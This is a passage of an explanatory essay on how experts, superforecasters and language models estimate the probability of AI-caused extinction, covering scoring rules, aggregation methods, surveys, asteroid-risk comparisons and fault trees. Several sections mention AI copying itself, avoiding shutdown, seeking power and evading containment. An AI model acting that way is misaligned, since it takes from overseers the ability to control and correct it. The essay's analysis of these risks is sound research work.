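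Whoever chooses the questions can also influence the result without meaning to. A test on recent AI progress would favour people who expected rapid change, and many of them also fear a catastrophe. A test on past false alarms about new technologies would favour sceptics. Both tests have correct answers, and Cooke's formula can't determine which is relevant.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

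Reciprocal scoring avoids the need for known answers. Researchers randomly divide accurate forecasters into two teams, and each team tries to predict the other's median forecast. The researchers can then score a prediction about 2100 within days by comparing it with the other team's median.

The hope is that teams will predict other thoughtful people best by thinking hard about the truth. If the teams can't communicate and each believes that the other is trying to answer the question properly, neither gains by doing anything else. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that there are other stable outcomes, in which teams collude or settle on a lazy guess, and that the rules have to make these impractical. Preventing such outcomes is harder once a similar group's median has been published, because a forecaster could repeat that number, such as the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI.

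A 2021 validation study led by Karger found that forecasts made under reciprocal scoring were often as accurate as forecasts from people asked to predict the events directly. This is encouraging, but the comparison is possible only when the outcome becomes known, and the two kinds of forecast could diverge on remote or unprecedented events. Karger and colleagues expect accuracy to decline under both methods as events become more distant, though more slowly under reciprocal scoring, and they present this as a projection to be tested.

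The main worry is that the method rewards consensus. Suppose Grace has good evidence that a risk is 10%, but she expects the other team to say 1%. She gets the best score by saying 1%. If both teams share a false belief, they can predict each other perfectly, and Karger and colleagues accept that such agreement is "no guarantee of truth". They propose asking Grace for both her own forecast and her prediction of the other team's. This records her disagreement, but nobody can reward her for it until the outcome is known.

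In the 2022 tournament, the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower estimates of extinction risk. This could mean that good judges of other people are also good judges of risk. It could equally reflect the makeup of the group, because people often assume that others think as they do. Someone whose opinion is close to the group's median will then predict that median well without special insight.

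### Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's plan

Reciprocal scoring is part of a larger plan that Karger and colleagues proposed shortly before the tournament. They wanted forecasters to compete at stating probabilities and also at asking useful questions, explaining their forecasts and judging policies.

One proposed way to find useful questions is an "evidence ratio". Forecasters estimate the risk of a catastrophe both if some earlier event happens and if it doesn't. The ratio is the gap between the two average estimates, divided by the typical spread of opinion within each case. If the averages are 12% and 4%, and the spreads are 5 and 3 percentage points, the ratio is 8 divided by 4, or 2. A question about whether the Red Sox will win the World Series scores close to zero, because the answer would barely change the estimates. The earlier event also has to be reasonably likely, since a question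 with an almost certain answer will rarely change anyone's mind. A high ratio shows that forecasters expect to learn from the answer, but they could all be wrong about what it would mean.

One proposal is to judge an explanation by how much it improves other people's forecasts. If a reader lowers a forecast from 30% to 10% after reading it and the event does not happen, the Brier penalty falls from 0.09 to 0.01, and the explanation scores 0.08. An eloquent argument that misled people would lose points. This method works only for questions whose outcomes become known, so an explanation of why AI will or won't cause extinction could be scored only on its shorter-range predictions.

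For policies, forecasters would estimate the risk without a measure and the risk if a government adopted it immediately. They would then not have to guess whether and when the measure will pass. An overall P(doom) includes that guess, which makes it a poor baseline. The difference between the two estimates is P₀ − P₁, the quantity used in the expected-loss argument, but nobody can ever observe what happens both with and without the measure.

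For small probabilities, Karger and colleagues recommend quantiles, logarithmic scoring, and trees that divide an unlikely outcome into more likely steps. They would also train forecasters in simulated worlds to work with chances below 1%. They reject scoring rules that penalise underestimates of existential risk more heavily than overestimates, because such rules would give forecasters a reason to exaggerate. They argue that if officials ignore any risk below 1%, researchers should educate the officials rather than change the forecasts.

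The plan is plausible, but its benefits are mostly conjecture. Its proposers give an example in which a policy chosen with ordinary advice cuts extinction risk from 10% to 8%, and one chosen with all their methods cuts it from 10% to 5.7%. They describe these effect sizes as guesswork.

### Combining the answers

Even perfectly honest answers have to be combined somehow, and for small probabilities the rule matters a great deal. Suppose three experts put the risk at 0.01%, 1% and 20%. The mean is 7% and the median is 1%. A third rule, the geometric mean of odds, multiplies the experts' odds and takes the cube root:

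(1/9,999 × 1/99 × 1/4)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0063

The geometric mean of odds corresponds to a probability of 0.63%. If the outcome is the death of 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is 560 million using the mean, 80 million using the median and 50 million using the geometric mean of odds. The three rules also respond very differently when one expert changes their estimate.

| The three forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
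|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1% | 0.63% |
| 1 in a million, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1% | 0.14% |
| 0.01%, 1%, 60% | 20% | 1% | 1.1% |

The mean of the experts' probabilities is the right one for calculating an expected loss if one of the experts has the correct model and each is equally likely to be that expert. But one alarmed or careless expert can determine the mean, and whether another expert answers 0.01% or one in a million barely affects it.

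The geometric mean of odds reflects that difference. It also has the advantage of giving the same result whether the experts update on new evidence before or after their forecasts are pooled. Suppose all three learn something that is ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Pooling the odds gives 5.9% in either order. With the mean, updating first gives 27% and pooling first gives 43%. A defender of the mean can reply that updating first leaves out a step. The pessimist gave this evidence a higher probability than the others did and so has earned more weight. Adding that weight produces 43% in both orders.

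Forecasting tournaments give some practical support for pooling odds. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments*, list weighted averages of log-odds among the methods that can extract wisdom from a crowd, and averaging log-odds with equal weights is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds. However, a single forecast of exactly zero makes the pooled figure zero, whatever the other forecasts are. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* leaves out the zeros when it combines the tournament's forecasts, which makes the calculation possible but excludes the most sceptical participants.

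The median is little affected by zeros, typing errors and deliberate exaggeration. It also stays the same whether people answer in percentages or as 1 in X, unless the format changes their opinions. The mean can depend heavily on the format. Forecasts of 1 in 100 and 1 in a million have a mean of about 0.5%, but averaging the two values of X gives roughly 1 in 500,000. The median's drawback is that it ignores how far apart the answers are. In the original example, the expert who said 20% accounts for almost all of the mean, but the median would still be 1% if the three experts had said 0.9%, 1% and 1.1%.

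The best rule for combining forecasts therefore depends on why the experts disagree. If each has seen different evidence, pooling the odds makes sense. Forecasting teams often then push the pooled figure further from 50%, because someone who had seen all the evidence would be more confident than any of the experts. Raising the odds to the power of 1.5, for example, lowers a forecast of 30% to 22%, but lowers one of 0.63% to 0.05%. Organisers can use past questions to check whether this adjustment improves forecasts around 30%, but they have far too few outcomes to check it for forecasts below 1%.

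## What experts have answered and why they disagree

Since 2022, surveys and forecasting exercises have produced median estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe ranging from 0.38% to 25%. Some of this variation reflects disagreement, but much of it arises because the questions covered different outcomes and deadlines.

| Who answered | When | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
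| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 3% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| A panel of AI experts | May to June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
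| 241 language models | November 2026 | Same as for the AI researchers | None | 10% |

Only two pairs of rows share a question: the first and second, and the third and last. The safety leaders' question also covered disempowerment and causes other than AI, so the gap between their 25% and the AI experts' 3% doesn't measure how much the two groups disagree.

### The 2022 tournament and the 2023 survey

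The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its participants worked in teams, and the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. Hadshar, who summarised the AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives medians for catastrophe and extinction. A catastrophe kills more than 10% of people within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population to below 5,000.

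| Deadline | Catastrophe, AI experts | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, AI experts | Extinction, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters', but by 2100 it is only eight times as high. Dividing each group's 2100 median for extinction by its median for catastrophe suggests that the experts thought about 25% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, and the superforecasters about 18%. This rough calculation suggests that the groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, and much less about whether humanity would survive one.

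Sceptical participants argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, partly because millions of people live in remote places that an AI would have little reason to reach. Worried participants replied that an AI could use bioweapons or improve itself until it found a method, and that it might need to succeed only once.

Different expectations about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive explain part of the gap. In a follow-up survey, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%, so the experts' figure was still six times as high. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%. The follow-up defined extinction less precisely than the tournament had, so these comparisons are approximate.

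In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. Some of them estimated the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high estimates. The question set no deadline, so the answers should have included even an AI takeover in the year 2400.

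### Estimates from 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the AI industry and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June. Panel members considered two scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best people at cognitive and physical tasks.

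| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Median expert, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The overall figure depends on how likely each scenario is. If we give each a 50% chance and treat the medians as one person's forecasts, the overall figure is 6% by 2100. Under rapid progress, the median expert put the probability of a catastrophe of this size from any cause at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI.

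Panel members agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before AI could kill 10% of humanity. Experts gave a median probability of 62%, and superforecasters 70%, to a smaller AI-driven disaster that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Since superforecasters gave the higher figure, their low estimates of extinction in the 2022 tournament probably don't reflect a general reluctance to expect harm from AI.

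Another study shows how much the threshold matters. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights (University of Queensland, 2026). A million deaths is 1/800 of the number the panel's definition requires. The experts assumed that nobody would act to reduce the risks.

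Even allowing for that, the two sets of answers are hard to reconcile. The panel's median answers imply about a 16% chance that an AI-driven event will kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2031. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The estimates could agree if the same disaster would count under many of the 18 headings, or if the 272 experts added up losses from many small incidents, such as frauds, while the panel considered single events.

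The safety leaders answered a survey before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who lead work on existential risk. Among the 59 who agreed to publication, the median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and none was below 5%. Respondents interpreted disempowerment in different ways. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not count it as disempowerment if people deliberately handed power to successors who shared many of their values.

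### Agreement among language models

On 6 November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 survey's question. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The standard deviation of the human researchers' answers was five times that of the models' answers. Kauk also asked the models for the most likely cause, and 88% of their answers were loss of control over AI.

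Such close agreement is less impressive than it would be among people who had reached their views independently, because language models learn from much the same text, including published surveys of experts. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities, and concluded that the 10% figure is unlikely to be an independent judgement.

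A simple formula shows how little a large number of similar opinions can add. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, then n models provide as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 241 models are worth about two independent opinions. Nobody can calculate the actual correlation from the answers, because that would require knowing the true probability. If every model had copied the same mistaken figure, they would agree perfectly.

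More expensive models gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical model in the cheapest price group to 13.2% in the most expensive. Price is a rough guide to capability, so Kauk considers whether better models' estimates partly reflect information about their own abilities. The data fit that idea but don't establish it. The estimates may also be exaggerated, since every model that Lee and colleagues tested on simulated cities overstated small risks. Kauk proposes testing models trained without published estimates. This would rule out direct copying of those figures, although the models would still have learned from people's arguments about AI.

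### Spread within groups

Medians also hide large differences between people in the same group. Without the seven tournament participants who said exactly zero, the middle 90% of experts' and superforecasters' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* notes that most of the zeros in the tournament's extinction forecasts came from superforecasters. For extinction by 2030, AI experts' answers ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

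In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal argues that the estimates are uncertain partly because nothing limits how bad a guess can be. Someone who doesn't know the population of Tanzania can still be sure that it is above 10,000 and below several billion. A guess about extinction has no such limits, so it can be wrong by a factor of millions.

Another reason is misplaced humility. In titotal's example, Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that Yellowstone won't have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is 700 times too high. People who know little about AI may make the same mistake. But we can tell that Ed is wrong only because geologists have a good estimate, and nobody has one for AI.

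Estimates that multiply several guesses vary even more. If six guesses are each typically wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about 15. If all six are too high by a factor of three, the product is 729 times too high.

Deference can make a group's answers too similar. A prominent thinker's rough guess of 5% may become the moderate position in a community, and newcomers may then treat the agreement as evidence. This could help explain why estimates cluster within a community, but not why experts and superforecasters stayed so far apart after months of discussion.

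Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that tournament participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, particularly on long-range questions, where no result would soon show they were wrong. They note that participants who were very worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. However, careful reasoners would do the same if they held a theory that predicts a normal present and a disastrous future. The worried participants also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts, which is stronger evidence of bias.

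### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Scott Alexander and others later suggested that opinions may not have moved because the tournament covered too many subjects for people to absorb the arguments about AI. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up project on AI alone. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project.

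The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and members of the effective altruism community suggested most of the experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and debating over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

They forecast whether an existential catastrophe would occur by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the world's annual output stays below $1 trillion or its population stays below 1 million. This definition excludes a future in which AI rules over a large and prosperous human population. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general, and that focusing on extinction could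 be misleading.

| Median forecast of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even the small changes in forecasts had little to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts did so because AI risk had begun to get more attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each side could also summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap.

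The two groups agreed about more than their headline forecasts suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would happen next. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

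Sceptics gave a 30% chance that, over the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy, and the concerned group gave 40%. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups disagreed partly about how soon AI would far surpass people in every field, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

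The two groups disagreed because sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived on most continents. Sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. They said demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds more than further argument.

### Questions that would have moved them

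Participants looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of participants, knowing the answer would on average reduce the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

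The effect is small partly because, mathematically, a person's present forecast must equal the average of their possible future forecasts, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Suppose Helen puts the risk at 25% and Ivan at 1%, and both give a worrying test result a 20% chance.

| | Helen's forecast | Ivan's forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| If the test is worrying | 45% | 3% | 42 points |
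| If it is not | 20% | 0.5% | 19.5 points |

The average gap after the test is 0.2 × 42 + 0.8 × 19.5, which is still 24 points. If Helen and Ivan agree on how likely each answer is, and her forecast stays above his whatever the answer, no question can reduce the gap on average. If Helen instead gave the worrying result a 40% chance and Ivan gave it 10%, and their forecasts after that result were unchanged, a reassuring result would put her at 11.7% and him at 0.8%. With a 25% chance of a worrying result, the average gap would then be 18.7 points.

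Rosenberg and colleagues note that experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament often agreed about short-term AI developments. That makes it hard to find a question whose answer would reduce the disagreement between such groups. In the collaboration, the concerned group's most informative questions were mostly about research on making AI safe, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. Economic effects and many kinds of progress in AI capabilities would have changed few minds, but each side expected to learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds.

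Events may change people's views more than debate does. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel answered the same question twice, nine months apart, about how important AI will be by 2040. On a ten-point scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. Their median dates for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, were also close, at 2050 and 2047. But AI could be extremely important without being dangerous, so these changes don't show that the groups now agree about extinction.

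### Tools, agents and causes

Other research suggests that experts have different ideas of what advanced AI will be. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI and found two clusters of respondents. One cluster saw AI as a controllable tool, expected future systems to have no goals of their own and thought people could always switch them off. The other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

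Many respondents did not know the basic concepts of AI safety. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Among people who knew a good deal about scalable oversight, which concerns how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the other respondents.

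Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with this research. However, the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was only −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers. When Field had respondents read a short passage on AI risk, their opinions barely changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but 80 hours of work on the subject did not make the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration much more worried either.

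In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to March 2026. They compared optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones, then identified the disagreements that would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

| What speakers disagreed about | Share of these disagreements |
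|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% |
| Values | 11.1% |

The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but they expect AI to develop differently. LeCun expects progress to be gradual enough for safety measures to keep up, and expects good AI systems to contain the bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep modifying themselves, and stresses that extinction is irreversible. Koçak and colleagues describe the wider dispute as one between design and emergence, meaning whether makers can determine how an AI behaves or its behaviour will develop in ways they can't foresee. This closely resembles the division Field found between tools and agents.

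Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the reasons they give may not be their real ones. Still, the analysis and the adversarial collaboration used very different methods, and both found that people disagreed mainly about how AI will develop. Evidence can in principle settle such disputes more easily than disputes about values, but many of the causal claims concern systems more capable than any that exist, so experiments on current models can test them only indirectly.

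### Who answers

Field emailed 1,090 people and got a response rate of about 10%, which he says is typical for surveys of AI experts. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. As in Manski's example of missing answers, the true share among everyone he emailed could be anywhere from about 8% to about 98%, depending on the views of those who didn't reply. The ends of that range are unlikely, but the survey alone can't rule them out. When fewer than half of the people invited to a survey reply, the median answer for the whole group could in principle be anywhere.

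Nonresponse could bias the survey results in either direction. People who worry about AI may be more likely to answer, while those who consider the question silly may ignore the invitation. But people who work on AI safety may be tired of surveys and not respond. People who believe that P(doom) has no meaning may refuse to give a number, so the results would leave out their view.

The safety leaders were selected much earlier, when they chose their careers, since few people make a career of preventing a disaster they consider extremely unlikely. One critic of the summit survey complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they already shared certain ideas, and had given them essays by prominent members of the same community to read. The 25% median describes that community well but is weak evidence about the views of AI researchers in general. The organisers of the adversarial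 collaboration, by contrast, chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between 0.12% and 20% doesn't show how far apart two typical experts would be.

### What lasting disagreement implies

Blee-Goldman argued that present evidence barely separates the rival frameworks but did not measure this. The adversarial collaboration provides a rough measure. Its participants expected that the answer to one of their top questions would, by 2030, close only about 5% of the gap between the groups' forecasts. This supports Blee-Goldman's claim for the next few years, though the figure reflects only what the participants expected to learn, and they may have missed better questions. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, which suggests that their disagreement about the period before 2100 is largely about timing.

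Followers of de Finetti see nothing incoherent in one person giving a probability of 0.12% and another giving 20%. A government that trusts both groups equally still has to choose how to combine them. The mean of the two medians is about 10%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%. Someone who prefers a range could use the two medians as its ends, but that range includes the threshold of about 0.24% below which spending nothing is optimal in Jones's main model.

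Narayanan and Kapoor can point to the same results as evidence that reasonable people reject high estimates of the risk, but reasonable people also reject the low ones. The sceptics did not treat their own figures as a reason to ignore AI, and one said that a 1% risk was high. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, between existential risks. When they imagined a world with no existing efforts and $50 billion to spend, superforecasters ended up putting nuclear weapons first and AI second. Both groups therefore supported doing more about AI, even though their estimates of the risk that it causes extinction by 2100 differed eightfold. Supporting more research does not imply supporting restrictions on AI companies, which Narayanan and Kapoor think need a much stronger justification.

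## Whether the risk can be estimated from parts that can be measured

Experts who give a probability of extinction from AI usually judge the whole risk at once. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroid impacts better, because they measure its parts separately and then combine them.

### How astronomers do it for asteroids

Nobody has recorded the impact of an asteroid more than 1 km across, but *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a model of near-Earth asteroids, gives an average interval between such impacts of about 640,000 years. Telescope surveys, corrected for the objects they miss, imply that about 830 asteroids of this size come near the Earth. Each has roughly a 0.19% chance of hitting the Earth in a million years, which gives a total of about 1.6 impacts per million years.

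Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from orbital mechanics. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) followed five million simulated asteroids for 150 years, and three of them struck the Earth. That is four chances in a billion per asteroid per year. With an estimated 22,800 asteroids more than 140 metres across, that rate implies one impact about every 11,000 years, while *NEOMOD 3* gives one every 20,000 years. Three hits are a small sample, and one more or one fewer would change the rate by a third. But three recent studies listed in the paper, including its own, agree to within a factor of about two.

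Small impacts offer another route to the answer. In a power law, the rate of impacts by objects larger than D is

R(D) = R₀ × (D/D₀)^(−b)

where R₀ is the measured rate for objects larger than D₀, and b sets how quickly impacts become rarer with size. Cheng and Scolnic (2026), in *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II*, use values of b from 1.8 to 2.7 for different records of impacts on the Earth. Suppose a 10-metre object arrives every ten years. Extending the law to 1 km gives one impact every 40,000 years if b is 1.8, and one every 2.5 million years if b is 2.7. Small impacts alone would therefore leave the rate of large ones uncertain by a factor of about 60, and counting the large asteroids removes most of that uncertainty.

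Using two methods also exposes mistakes. Cheng and Scolnic found that records of fireballs and explosions in the atmosphere imply between 2 and 21 times as many 10-metre impacts as their model predicts, a gap astronomers have not explained.

The method works because large and small asteroids obey the same physics, astronomers can count the large ones before they hit, and asteroids don't change course in response to a forecast. AI catastrophe meets none of these conditions. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice isn't a small version of an AI takeover, nobody can count the future systems that might attempt one, and both developers and AI systems may react to what people expect of them.

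Even for asteroids, the consequences, including whether people would survive, are much harder to estimate than the rate. Astronomers have a good estimate of how often a 5 km asteroid hits Earth. *Dark Primitive Asteroids Account for a Large Share of K/Pg-Scale Impacts* (2021) puts it at once every 30 to 60 million years. A large enough impact might raise so much dust that photosynthesis stopped, but Nugent and colleagues note that there is little data to check models of such global effects against.

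### A review of 67 estimates

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard. Researchers had used past frequencies for volcanoes, solar storms and asteroids, but every source on AI relied at least partly on someone's opinion.

The two influenza estimates that differed more than ten-millionfold both came from multiplying the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection escapes and spreads. *Gain-of-Function Research* reports both estimates. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance of starting a pandemic at 0.01% to 0.1% for each year that a laboratory does such work. Ron Fouchier, who did some of this research, started from the same data, allowed for the special precautions in his own laboratory, and estimated one pandemic every 33 billion years. The difference came from judgements about how well the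 precautions work.

More detailed work can narrow such a gap. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a later assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which put the yearly chance of a pandemic from accidents in all US research of this kind at 0.002% to 0.1%. That range still spans a factor of 50, even though researchers can inspect the laboratories and read accident records.

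Beard and colleagues also discuss Gordon Woo's proposal to learn from near misses. If a certain kind of asteroid strikes with a probability of 0.4% a year, there is a 67% chance that a century of records contains no strike, and an estimate based on those records would be too low. Counting asteroids that passed close by would correct this. AI developers could keep similar records of systems that tried to evade control and failed, although someone would have to judge how close each attempt came to causing a disaster.

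Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, replied to the review. In his summary, *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, he argues that estimating this probability requires studying how severe an event would be. If nuclear war has a 1% chance of happening and would then have a 5% chance of ending civilisation, the probability of a catastrophe from nuclear war is 0.05%. Most of the studies in the review estimated only the chance of the event, which is the 1% in this example. Baum also notes that the methods Beard and colleagues rated highest were generally the hardest to use. He would therefore quantify a risk only when the number could affect a decision, and he says officials often learn more from the analysis behind a number than from the number.

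### A fault tree for AI

Safety engineers often break a disaster into parts with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the disaster and works backwards through the failures that could produce it. An AND gate means every failure below it must happen, so engineers multiply their probabilities. An OR gate means any one failure below it is enough. If two independent failures under an OR gate have probabilities of 10% and 20%, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28%.

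Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for an AI that repeatedly improves itself. Near the top are six conditions joined by AND gates:

1. An AI can become superintelligent by improving itself.
2. People build an AI capable of starting this process.
3. Measures to contain it fail.
4. Its designers fail to give it safe goals.
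5. It does not develop safe goals on its own.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on its unsafe goals.

Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they considered many of them too uncertain to quantify without much more research. The result would depend heavily on the values chosen. If each condition has a 60% chance of holding given the ones before it, the product is 4.7%, while at 80% it is 26%.

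The tree is still useful without numbers because it shows where a safety measure would act. For example, keeping an AI disconnected from the world affects the third condition, and research on its goals affects the fourth. The tree also suggests which events to watch for. But it covers only AI that improves itself and seizes control, and Barrett and Baum assume for the purposes of the model that losing control is not in itself a catastrophe. The product of the six probabilities would therefore exclude terrorists using AI to make weapons and people gradually giving up control without any disaster.

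### Four survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways humanity might survive the next few thousand years. They consider four:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so powerful.
- **Alignment:** AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals prevent it from destroying humanity.
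- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable AI systems that have the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. "Destroyed" here includes a drastic, lasting fall in population and a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. Each probability in the table assumes that the stories to its left have failed.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
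|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply that factor to the probability of survival, which is only about three times as high for the optimist as for the pessimist. They also describe a hesitant pessimist who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance. The probability of destruction is then between 32% and 81%, although the paper gives the lower end as 24%.

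They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%, and that only an unreasonably confident person could dismiss it, because every story faces a serious difficulty. A ban, for example, would have to hold for thousands of years although every country and company would gain by breaking it. But an estimate below 5% doesn't require great confidence. Someone who gives each of the four stories a 53% chance gets a risk of 4.9%. An estimate below 1% requires about 68% for each. The argument is therefore much stronger evidence that the risk isn't negligible than that it is at least 5%.

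Starting from survival also requires sceptics to say which survival story they believe. They can still dismiss a detailed story of how AI kills everyone as speculation, but the survival story they choose may be speculative too.

### The trouble with multiplying stages

A fault tree underestimates the risk if it omits a route to disaster, whereas a list of survival stories overestimates the risk if it omits a way humanity could survive. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that there may be other survival stories, but leave readers to work them out. One might be that several powerful AI systems would keep one another in check, which Barrett and Baum list as a possible safety measure. If an additional story had a 50% chance of saving humanity after the other four failed, it would halve every figure in the last column of the table.

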